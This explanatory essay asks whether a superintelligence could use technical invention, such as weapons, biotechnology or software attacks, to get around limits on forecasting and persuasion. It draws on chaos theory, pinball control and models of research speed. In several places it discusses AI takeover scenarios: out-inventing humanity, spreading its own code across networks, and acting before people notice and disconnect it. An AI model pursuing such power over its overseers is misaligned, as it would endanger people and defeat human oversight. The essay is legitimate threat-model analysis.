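# Can a superintelligence invent its way around the limits of prediction and persuasion?

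## Limits on prediction and persuasion, and the claim that invention avoids them

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, and much of the debate about what one could do is over whether its greater ability would give it much more influence over the world or only a little more. Some writers expect only a little more, because steering events requires predicting what will happen and persuading people. If both skills have low upper limits, a vastly smarter agent would be only somewhat better at them than a skilled human. Other writers reply that a superintelligence would not need to excel at either, since it could invent weapons, biotechnology or software attacks that change what is possible.

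The low-ceiling view is a claim about diminishing returns to intelligence, meaning that each further gain in cognitive ability adds less to what an agent can achieve. Forecasting gives the cleanest example, because forecasters keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score: take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score over many such events is

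(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Skill can shrink only the (*q* − *p*)² term, which is the forecaster's own mistake. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error, which no reasoner could remove because the outcome is random or too sensitive to unmeasured details. For an event with a 70% chance, the irreducible error is 0.21, so a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. One who is off by ten percentage points scores 0.22, and one who is off by twenty scores 0.25. Reducing the mistake from twenty points to ten therefore lowers the score three times as much as reducing it from ten to zero.

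The formula takes *p* as given, but *p* depends on what a forecaster could know. A doctor who has seen the blood test works with a different probability from one who has not. If the future is open in the way Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* describes, several futures could follow from the same present state, and some error would remain for any mind. Nobody has measured how much of the error in forecasting elections or wars is of that kind, and most of the disagreement below is about how much there is.

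### The case for low ceilings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the idea into predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how AI will change society, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They attribute machines' large advantage over humans at chess to speed, because chess rewards long, fast chains of calculation and human brains are slow. They think speed hardly matters in most real-world tasks, and that in many of them irreducible error is high and human performance is already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks: persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the human forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

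The words about self-interest matter because tests of AI persuasion often require little or no sacrifice. They ask people only whether they believe a claim, or whether they will give up a small bonus to charity, which many people do unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one such test, with a £20 bonus, and doubt that we can learn much from it about persuading someone to do something dangerous. They also admit that their predictions are somewhat imprecise, since they do not know how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience or poorly calibrated probabilities.

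Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, had already reached a similar view by considering time horizons. A complex weather model is much more accurate than a rule of thumb a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further, until it does no better than a simple baseline. Barak and Edelman, who are also computer scientists, expect the same pattern in forecasts about companies and countries. These systems contain many people who are themselves hard to predict, and they are chaotic in a loose sense (small differences grow until detailed prediction fails). Extra intelligence helps in a middle range, where questions are too irregular for a rule of thumb but still predictable enough to answer.

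Barak and Edelman therefore distinguish between two kinds of work. People can judge a bridge design, a program or a scientific paper on its merits soon after it is finished, but they can't confidently assess a ten-year corporate strategy until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to dominate the first kind of work and to have only a small advantage, if any, in the second. An AI engineer would be very useful but an AI chief executive much less so, because elaborate plans of moves and counter-moves are of little use when events keep departing from them.

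*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* offers less evidence on persuasion, mainly the experience of trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. A reader replied in the LessWrong comments that a person is clearly better at this than another dog would be, because the person distracts the dog or offers it something it wants more. The objection is fair, and it also hints at the argument from invention, since the person succeeds partly by introducing an option that was not there before.

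For evidence about leaders, Barak and Edelman use cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance exams, taken from work by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
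| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above average, but they do not. Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much.

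Selection for other traits would produce the same table. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy pointed out that greater intelligence might be a sizable advantage at every level, but if other traits also matter, choosing people for those traits lowers their average intelligence. For a rough calculation, suppose that success depends equally on ten independent traits, including intelligence, and that the top job goes to the person with the highest total out of a thousand. The winners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though this model has no diminishing returns and an extra point of intelligence helps a genius exactly as much as anyone else. The Swedish scores therefore can't show whether returns to intelligence diminish. They do rise with company size, which is mild evidence that intelligence helps, but they cover only the human range,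 so they provide little evidence about minds outside it.

### Is the ceiling at the human level?

Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He accepts that some error is irreducible but doubts that human forecasters have reached that limit: "We just see no reason to place this at the human level." He points out that there is no single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of a hundred people would lose to the best in a city of a million, who would lose to the best in the world. He also argues that natural selection on the savanna did not reward good Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum.

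He adds that past guesses at the human ceiling in forecasting would have been too low. Someone in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting with formal statistics, and he went on to identify "superforecasters", a small group of people who consistently beat earlier bests. Someone in 2010 would have picked individual superforecasters, but around 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways of weighting and combining many people's forecasts.

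This argument works well against anyone who treats the current record as a ceiling. But it does not show how much room is left, because forecasters would also keep breaking records while approaching a fixed limit. Alexander partly concedes this. He writes that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much", and that it is more plausible that forecasting is near its theoretical maximum than that, for example, energy generation is. This concession barely weakens his case, because energy generation is a technology, and a superintelligence would do well to spend its time on technology if there is a lot of room for improvement there and not much in forecasting.

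AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best humans. In an earlier round of ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, the best model was 0.017 Brier points behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated that gap with about a year of progress. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a snapshot of human performance. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench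 by 11 August had reliably beaten the market price that came with the question. This may mean that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling, but copying the price would produce the same result.

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions on policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised about 21 pence more for charity from a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect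 had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. These results don't support so strong a claim. AI has matched superforecasters but does not yet have a meaningful lead over them. Narayanan and Kapoor had also excluded cheap, voluntary acts from their claim about persuasion, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is an act of that kind. They do look wrong about speed. They treated slowness as a human weakness that matters in chess and hardly anywhere else, but speed made the difference in these conversations. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The AI gained its edge through volume rather than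 a deeper way of influencing people, but it still persuaded them for a while.

### The invention argument

The invention argument is that low limits on prediction and persuasion would not matter much, because a superintelligence's main advantage is creating new technical options, which make superior forecasting and persuasion unnecessary. One source of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists "technology research" as a cognitive superpower separate from hacking, economic productivity, intelligence amplification, strategizing and social manipulation. On that list, an AI with no special skill at strategy or manipulation could still be formidable. The other source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which sketches how an AI might go from theoretical work to molecular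 nanotechnology, and so to physical power, without waiting for human industry.

Neither of them set the argument out in steps. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. What an agent can achieve depends on the technology it has, as well as on how well it foresees events and wins people over.
2. Ability goes on paying off in technical invention well above the human level, even if it soon stops paying off in forecasting and persuasion.
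3. A superintelligence could therefore design weapons, biotechnology or software attacks that humans could not design in the same time.
4. It could turn some of those designs into working things before anyone stopped it or caught up.
5. To do this and to use the results, it would need no more skill in forecasting and persuasion than capable humans already have.
6. So low ceilings on forecasting and persuasion do not put a low ceiling on what a superintelligence could achieve.

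Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that technology is a source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that modern humans have more of it than their ancestors because of better knowledge and tools, with much the same brains. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. It is much less certain that a superintelligence could turn its designs into working technology, or that it could do so with only ordinary foresight and powers of persuasion.

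A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued to Barak and Edelman that if long, intricate plans give a superintelligence no advantage, it will instead make short, simple plans that rest on superior engineering, such as breaking into computer networks and spreading its own code. The limits on long-range strategy would still be real, but they would not affect these plans.

In the same comments, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave a different argument that a better planner could get far ahead. She said long-range prediction fails in systems that settle down and stop depending on where they started, but the growth of resources and technology has not settled down and has no upper bound that matters on the relevant scale. Barak answered that such growth has a predictable part, which a simple baseline captures about as well as anything, and a chaotic part, which is noise over the long run. This seems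 right about forecasting but misses the point about invention, because people may be able to predict from a trend line how good batteries will be in ten years without knowing how to make one.

Barak and Edelman have a better answer. They grant that AI will be a superb inventor, but humans will have AI inventors too. Technical research consists largely of pieces of work that people can judge on their merits, so AI systems with short-term goals should be good at it, and such systems can work for human employers. Barak and Edelman therefore compare an AI that has long-term goals of its own with people who use these short-term systems, rather than with people as they are today, and they doubt that the AI would have an insurmountable advantage. For instance, people could defend against hacking by using AI to write far more software whose security they can prove mathematically.

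The invention argument would then have to show that a superintelligence could out-invent humanity plus its machines, not just unaided humans. Barak and Edelman's answer assumes that people can rely on their AI inventors, which one LessWrong commenter doubted because chatbots do not reliably do what their users want. It also assumes that the human side has comparable systems at about the same time. Even then, the fight may be uneven, since a new weapon may be far easier to make than a countermeasure. Their answer is strong where defence is easy and quick, but having equally clever machines may help little where defence is slow.

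### Four questions for any invention

These questions cannot be settled for technology in general, because inventions differ too much. A mathematical proof needs little beyond thought, while a vaccine needs months of human trials. But we can ask them about particular technologies, such as the atomic bomb, molecular nanotechnology, drugs and vaccines, software attacks and new results in cryptography.

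1. How much could its inventors design by thought alone? Theory, calculation and simulation are where a superintelligence should have its greatest advantage, so the larger this share, the better for the invention argument.
2. How much testing did it need? A test cycle is one round of building or preparing something, testing it and reading the result. Some cycles take as long for a genius as for anyone else, and they then set an experimental bottleneck on the speed of invention, though a smarter inventor may need fewer of them.
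3. What did development cost? This covers the labour, materials, equipment and money that turn a design into a working and usable thing. An AI that owns no factories has to get these from somebody.
4. What forecasting and persuasion did it still require? Somebody had to pick the project before knowing that it would succeed, talk others into paying for it and working on it, and guess how opponents would respond. The more of this an invention demanded, the less it could have served as a way around the limits on prediction and persuasion.

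## Pinball: controlling what cannot be predicted

Chaos theory supports the strictest version of the low-ceiling view because it can prove that some forecasts are impossible for any mind. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example, and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, instead used pinball, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

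### Twelve bounces

Heninger's version of the game keeps only the three round disks near the top of the board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the three form a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball never slows down, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine also has a slope and powered bumpers, which make the ball even harder to predict.

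Imagine two balls travelling in the same direction along paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is round, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If a ball's path is aimed a distance *b* to one side of the centre of a disk of radius *R*, it hits the surface at an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. Shifting the path by *d* changes *θ* by *d*/(*R* cos *θ*), and the bounce doubles that change in the ball's outgoing direction. By the time the two balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

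2*L* × *d*/(*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

Every further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after twelve bounces is 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one of the two balls could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it.

Better instruments extend predictions surprisingly little. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only about nine more. Weather forecasting has also improved slowly. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reported that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain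 of four days in about forty years.

Heninger grants that a superintelligence with finer cameras and smoother parts might predict the ball's path better than people can after eight bounces, but he sets a limit of twelve for any intelligence. He bases this limit partly on quantum mechanics, whose effect he overstates. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, but the effect is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit on precision at about one ten-millionth of an atom's width, which would allow about ten more bounces. In practice, heat and tiny flaws in the metal would ruin the forecast long before that. The exact limit hardly matters, because no intelligence could predict a hundred bounces.

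### From forecasting to skill

Heninger concludes that chaos limits skill as well as forecasting. If you don't know what will happen, he writes, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well." The essay is part of a wider investigation of chaos he carried out with Aysja Johnson. They conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses three games to illustrate three kinds of task. Most people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. In chess, it was possible to play a lot better than the best humans, and computers have done so since 1997. In pinball, the limit on skill is low for every player, because nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

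AI Impacts then applies the idea to persuasion. Neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, typically on a timescale of less than a second. Where a brain behaves like this, even the most accurate copy would soon stop matching the original, so a superintelligence could not choose its words by trying them out on a simulated person. The group therefore dismisses as ridiculous the kind of story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone.

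Chaos is a good argument against plans like that, but a weaker one against ordinary persuasion, which can rely on tendencies many people share. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, and that statistical forecasts may be possible even where detailed ones fail. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI beat elite debaters without a model of anyone's neurons.

AI Impacts also does not go as far as Barak and Edelman, who conclude that people with specialised AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and the group expects intelligence to give some advantage even in chaotic systems. Even where extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system may take a lot of it.

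### Playing without predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball's path through the chaotic parts of the board. Heninger explains that professionals try to keep the ball out of those parts. They catch it with the flippers and then carefully aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and sends it back to them.

Heninger's critics took this as a refutation of his claim about skill, and they were largely right. His calculation limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a ball moving among the disks. A player who rarely lets the ball reach the disks rarely needs that forecast, and the calculation does not establish how high that player can score.

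Such players have control, which means acting on a system to make it go where they want rather than predicting where it will go by itself. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it back within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, the ball would be half a millimetre off at the next disk, and the next nudge would correct it. Twelve bounces without nudges would require atomic precision, but with them the player could continue indefinitely using equipment a million times coarser. Chaos also reduces the force needed for each nudge, because a very small push now makes a large difference a few bounces later.

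Sometimes control does not even require measurement. A pendulum standing upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but it can stay up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. Andrew Stephenson described this in 1908, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained it in 1951 by separating the pendulum's fast trembling from its slow swing. Averaged over many shakes, the trembling pushes a slightly tilted pendulum back towards the vertical. For small, fast shaking, the upside-down position is stable when

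(*Aω*)² > 2*gl*

where *A* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its midpoint, *ω* is the shaking frequency in radians per second, *l* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves half a centimetre each way needs about 45 shakes a second. The motor has no sensor and makes no forecast.

Speed can also replace a forecast of what a person will do. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can reliably predict an opponent who chooses at random, but a robot from Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Japan wins anyway. Its high-speed camera detects the shape of the opponent's hand as it forms, and the robot makes the winning shape almost immediately.

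A player could also change the pinball machine, for instance by adding flippers or steering the ball with an electromagnet. Gwern Branwen's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists ways to convince someone else that you have a high score, beginning with paying a professional to play for you. The list is partly meant to answer the claim that chaos rules out arbitrarily high scores. As in the invention argument, these tricks add options that the game did not offer. But some still require social skill, because the professional has to accept the deal and a faked score is useless unless the other person believes it.

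One of Heninger's readers replied more generally that nobody with a superintelligence would ask it to predict unpredictable things. They would ask it for a plan to solve their problem, and it would come up with one that did not depend on such predictions. This is plausible where such a plan exists, but for some goals, such as winning a close election honestly, there may not be one.

### How far ahead a planner needs to see

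The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) work out a version of this trade-off in detail in *Prediction*. They ask how much long-run forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting as new forecasts arrive.

Their decision-maker chooses a number *x* in every period, such as a firm's output or the rate of a tax. The best choice, *θ*, changes over time, and nobody knows its future values. Each period costs

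½(*x* − *θ*)² + ½*α*(*x* − previous *x*)²

The first term is the loss from choosing the wrong number, and the second is the penalty for changing it, which is larger when *α* is larger. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so one big jump is penalised more than several small steps that cover the same distance. This makes long-run forecasts more valuable, since an early warning lets the decision-maker move gradually. In every period she receives a new forecast for each future period, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how far ahead that period is.

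In the 2018 working version, Millner and Heyen show that her best choice is a weighted average of her current position and her best guesses about the present and all future periods. The weights on the guesses shrink by a constant factor with each period ahead. The table gives the weights from their formula if she values a gain next period at 95% of the same gain now. An *α* of 3 is already a high cost, at which she follows only about a tenth of the variation in *θ*.

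| What the choice depends on | Weight when *α* = 1 | Weight when *α* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | 38.7% | 57.6% |
| Best guess for this period | 38.7% | 19.2% |
| Best guess for the next period | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Best guesses for 2 to 9 periods ahead | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| Best guesses for 10 or more periods ahead | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

The value of a long-run forecast depends on more than these weights, because the distant future is also where she knows least and has most to learn. When Millner and Heyen consider small improvements at each distance separately, forecasts of the far future can look the most valuable. They look less valuable when Millner and Heyen allow for updating, because she gets a new forecast of the same event each period as it approaches. Good short-run forecasts will therefore correct most of the errors in the long-run ones before the event arrives.

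To measure this effect, they give the decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts at all distances. She puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little beyond ten, even when changes are very expensive.

Tight limits on long-run forecasting would therefore hamper a superintelligence less than one might expect, as long as it could keep adjusting. Governments and companies already get by this way, so a superintelligence would have an advantage over them only if it made better short-run forecasts or adjusted faster and with fewer resources.

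The model also leaves out much of what matters in a conflict. Millner and Heyen point out that their decision-maker cannot affect the changes around her. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world's efforts to cut emissions, which alter the climate itself. The model also has no opponent, and the decision-maker can always correct a mistake later at some cost. The AEA contrasts such planners with farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot switch if the weather turns out badly. Releasing a weapon is more like the farmers' choice, because it is hard to reverse.

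### Removing steps from a plan

An invention can remove the need to influence certain people at all, which feedback cannot do. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a plan has five steps that depend on other people, such as getting a loan or talking a supplier into a deal. Each step succeeds independently of the others, and no amount of intelligence can raise its chance of success above 80%. The whole plan then has at most a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of success.

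Now suppose an invention makes three of the steps unnecessary. The other two both succeed with probability 0.8², or 64%, but the invention also has to work. If it works with probability *q*, the new plan succeeds with probability 0.64*q*. This beats the old plan only if *q* is above 0.8³, or about 51%.

The invention has to be more reliable if it adds social steps. With one new step, such as persuading a laboratory to make something, it must work more than 64% of the time, and with two, more than 80%. It must also be more reliable if the planner can retry each failed step once with the same odds, because each step then succeeds 96% of the time and the original five-step plan succeeds 82% of the time. Even an invention that adds no social steps would then have to work more than 88% of the time to be worth choosing.

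The result also depends on the steps being independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because one suspicious official can block all of them, the original plan's chance of success is closer to 80% than to 33%, and removing three steps gains little. Inventions are most useful for replacing social steps that succeed or fail independently and allow only one attempt.

### How far the analogy goes

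A pinball player has working flippers within reach. To control some part of the world, a superintelligence would also need sensors and working devices there, and it would have to keep them. In the nudging example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 6 cm after four bounces without a correction, and the ball is lost. AI Impacts similarly points out that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but have to readjust every day as the uncertainty grows. An AI with no equipment of its own would have to persuade people to give it access or break into machines that they already run.

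People also respond to being controlled. If they noticed an AI steering events, they could disconnect it, change the rules or make some of their own choices at random. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring back the chaos that good players avoid. The rock-paper-scissors robot would lose its advantage if both players had to write down their choices in secret. A countermeasure can be much simpler than the plan it defeats, but a fast enough controller might finish before anyone noticed.

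Invention also requires prediction, but mostly of physics. The builder of a Kapitza pendulum has to know how hard to shake it, since it falls over if shaken too weakly and can start to spin or move chaotically if shaken too strongly. Such forecasts are often much more reliable than forecasts about people, because the same equations hold every time and an engineer can choose a design that stays well within the range where they work. A bridge builder needs to know the strongest wind the bridge must survive, but not the weather on a particular day ten years from now. This is a good reason to think that invention could get around tight limits on forecasting what people will do. The argument is weaker for devices that depend on poorly understood physics or biology, because an inventor cannot trust the equations and has to build and test prototypes.

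## Models of research: how much testing intelligence can save

Even when experiments are the bottleneck, a smarter inventor can gain by thinking faster between tests and by needing fewer of them. Several recent models of research estimate these gains. Nobody can check the estimates against a real superintelligence, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions the estimates depend on.

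### Choosing what to test

The simplest model comes from Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines an inventor with a pool of untested ideas, of which a fraction *r* would work. With probability *β* the inventor spots the best idea in the pool and tests it. Otherwise she picks an idea at random, which works with probability *r*. The chance that any given test is productive is therefore

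*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

In this model, *β* measures intelligence on a scale from 0, for an inventor who guesses blindly, to 1, for one who never wastes a test. Luuk puts an ordinary researcher at 0.1 and a superintelligence at 0.9. Dividing the superintelligence's chance of success by the researcher's shows how many times fewer tests the superintelligence needs.

| Share of ideas that work (*r*) | Productive tests, ordinary researcher | Productive tests, superintelligence | Speed-up |
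|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 10% | 90% | 9 |

Intelligence helps most where good ideas are rare, but the speed-up can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Suppose a project needs 30 productive tests and one idea in ten works. The ordinary researcher will run about 158 tests and the superintelligence about 33. If each test takes ten days, the researcher will need 4.3 years and the superintelligence 11 months. If each test takes one minute, they will need a little over two and a half hours and 33 minutes. The superintelligence is nearly five times as fast in both cases, but an opponent who needs six months to respond would have time to react to either of them only if the tests take ten days.

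Luuk also simulated a more complicated search, with 100 real ideas in each run. The inventor can test some ideas only after confirming others, and an idea's value can depend on which others are already in place. Luuk then added duds, which never help. The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that the inventor took to find every available improvement.

| Setting | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Perfect selector (*β* = 1) | Speed-up from ordinary to superintelligence |
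|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three duds per real idea | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, nine duds per real idea | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Physical: as digital, but each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |

Adding duds raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because it slows the ordinary researcher down. The superintelligence takes about as long as before. Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects sudden technological leaps, since intelligence adds little when the search is easy, and even a superintelligence has to wait for its tests when the search is hard. He accepts that this wait matters little when tests are digital and fast, as they often are in software attacks.

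In the last two rows, even a perfect selector needs about nine tests in each setting. These take 902 time units in the physical setting and only 9.4 in the digital one because Luuk set a physical test to last a hundred times as long. The simulation therefore illustrates the experimental bottleneck but isn't new evidence for it.

### Where people belong on the scale

The ceiling of 9 also depends on the *β* of 0.1 that Luuk chose by hand for human researchers. If the right value is 0.01, the ceiling is 90, and if it is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.8. Luuk also tried a much weaker researcher, with a *β* of 0.009 and a ceiling of 100, and the simulated speed-up reached 55. Nobody has measured *β* for real scientists, and it surely varies by field.

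The limit can also be stated without *β*. A perfect selector makes every test productive, so better selection can't speed research up by more than one divided by the share of tests that are productive now. If one human experiment in five is productive, the limit is 5, and if one in fifty is, the limit is 50. In principle somebody could count this share from laboratory records, but it would be hard to decide which tests were productive, because researchers often learn from a failed experiment what to try next, whereas in Luuk's model a failure only rules out one idea.

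A bigger limitation of the model is that every inventor works from the same list. Luuk argues that planning cannot reduce the number of productive tests below a minimum set by the problem. This is true of a given problem, but an inventor can often choose a different one. A superintelligence might notice a design that needs three productive tests where the obvious design needs thirty. That would reduce the number of productive tests by another factor of ten, but the model doesn't show how often such designs exist.

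### When only part of the work speeds up

Luuk counts only tests, but research also involves tasks such as reading, calculating and building equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a budget spread over many tasks. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how badly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

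The third of these is the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones represents by a number *θ*. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output *x* of all the tasks:

(average of *x*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

If *θ* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and gains at one task can raise it without limit. If *θ* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. Take two equally important tasks that both start with an output of 1. If one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. As *θ* becomes more negative, the result approaches the output of the weakest task.

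Now let AI become infinitely good at tasks that take up a share *s* of research spending. With *θ* at −1, and with the laboratory free to move its money around, progress per dollar rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)²

Equipment, materials, buildings and other inputs besides labour make up about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, progress would speed up 2.25 times. But AI cannot replace a microscope or a building, and if it does only half of the work of these inputs, progress would speed up 1.44 times.

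The gains are far larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. In the same example, the gain is a factor of 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 if it takes over half, and 225 if it takes over 90%. These figures are too high, because the calculation again treats every microscope and particle accelerator as infinitely productive. They still support Jones's main conclusion that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. A superintelligence would by definition do nearly all the thinking, so its speed-up would depend on how much of the work is physical. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

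To estimate how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Jones relies on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which put *θ* at about −1 in the median scientific or technological field. That work compared teams of people, so the estimate may not hold for teams of machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him his whole life by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence about the narrow task of calculation, but weaker evidence about an AI that could also ask the questions and design the studies.

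A simpler calculation connects Jones's and Luuk's models. Suppose thinking takes 20% of a project's time and testing takes 80%, in a fixed order. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 80% as long, so it goes only 1.25 times faster, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Jones's formula gives about 1.56 when thinking takes 20% of the spending, because his laboratory can shift its budget and use abundant thinking to make up for some of the other work. In the simpler calculation, if the inventor also needs 4.8 times fewer tests, as in Luuk's example, testing shrinks to about 17% of the original time, and the whole project goes six times faster.

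Needing fewer tests would by itself make research 2.7 times as fast. Adding the 1.25-fold speed-up from faster thinking gives more than the product of the two, because once the tests are few, thinking takes up a large share of the remaining time. Most of the benefit comes from using better thinking to cut the 80% of a scientist's week that goes on testing, so anyone who looks only at the time spent thinking will underestimate a superintelligence.

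### Thinking in place of testing

Better thinking can also get more out of each test. In Luuk's model a test gives one yes or no about one idea, but a real test can provide information about several ideas at once. Suppose an engineer wants to know how seven possible changes affect a noisy process. With one unchanged run and one run for each change, she could judge each change only by comparing two single runs. If she instead arranges the eight runs so that each change is present in four and absent from the other four, she can judge each change by comparing four runs with four. Testing one change at a time would take 32 runs to get the same precision. The combined design works as long as the changes do not interfere with each other much.

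A well-designed experiment can settle several findings at once, while even a perfect selector needs at least one test for each. This weakens Luuk's reply that richer experiments would add little because a perfect selector already uses close to the fewest possible tests. He is more persuasive about faster tests, since a new method of measurement has to be checked against the old one at the old speed. He grants that later tests could then be much quicker and that his simulation leaves this out. The simulation also leaves out inventors who combine earlier results into something new, which is a large part of engineering.

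Simulation is the most ambitious substitute for testing. Where engineers trust the equations, it can replace a ten-day test with a few minutes of computing. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that this will work for most tasks, because the necessary data do not exist until somebody acts in the world. Reed is mainly arguing against the idea that AI could become superintelligent inside an isolated data centre, but the objection also applies to simulated testing. For example, a simulator has no data on how customers react to a product that nobody has offered them. Reed's analogy is spending weeks alone planning a twelve-hour board game and finding the plan useless after about five minutes of play.

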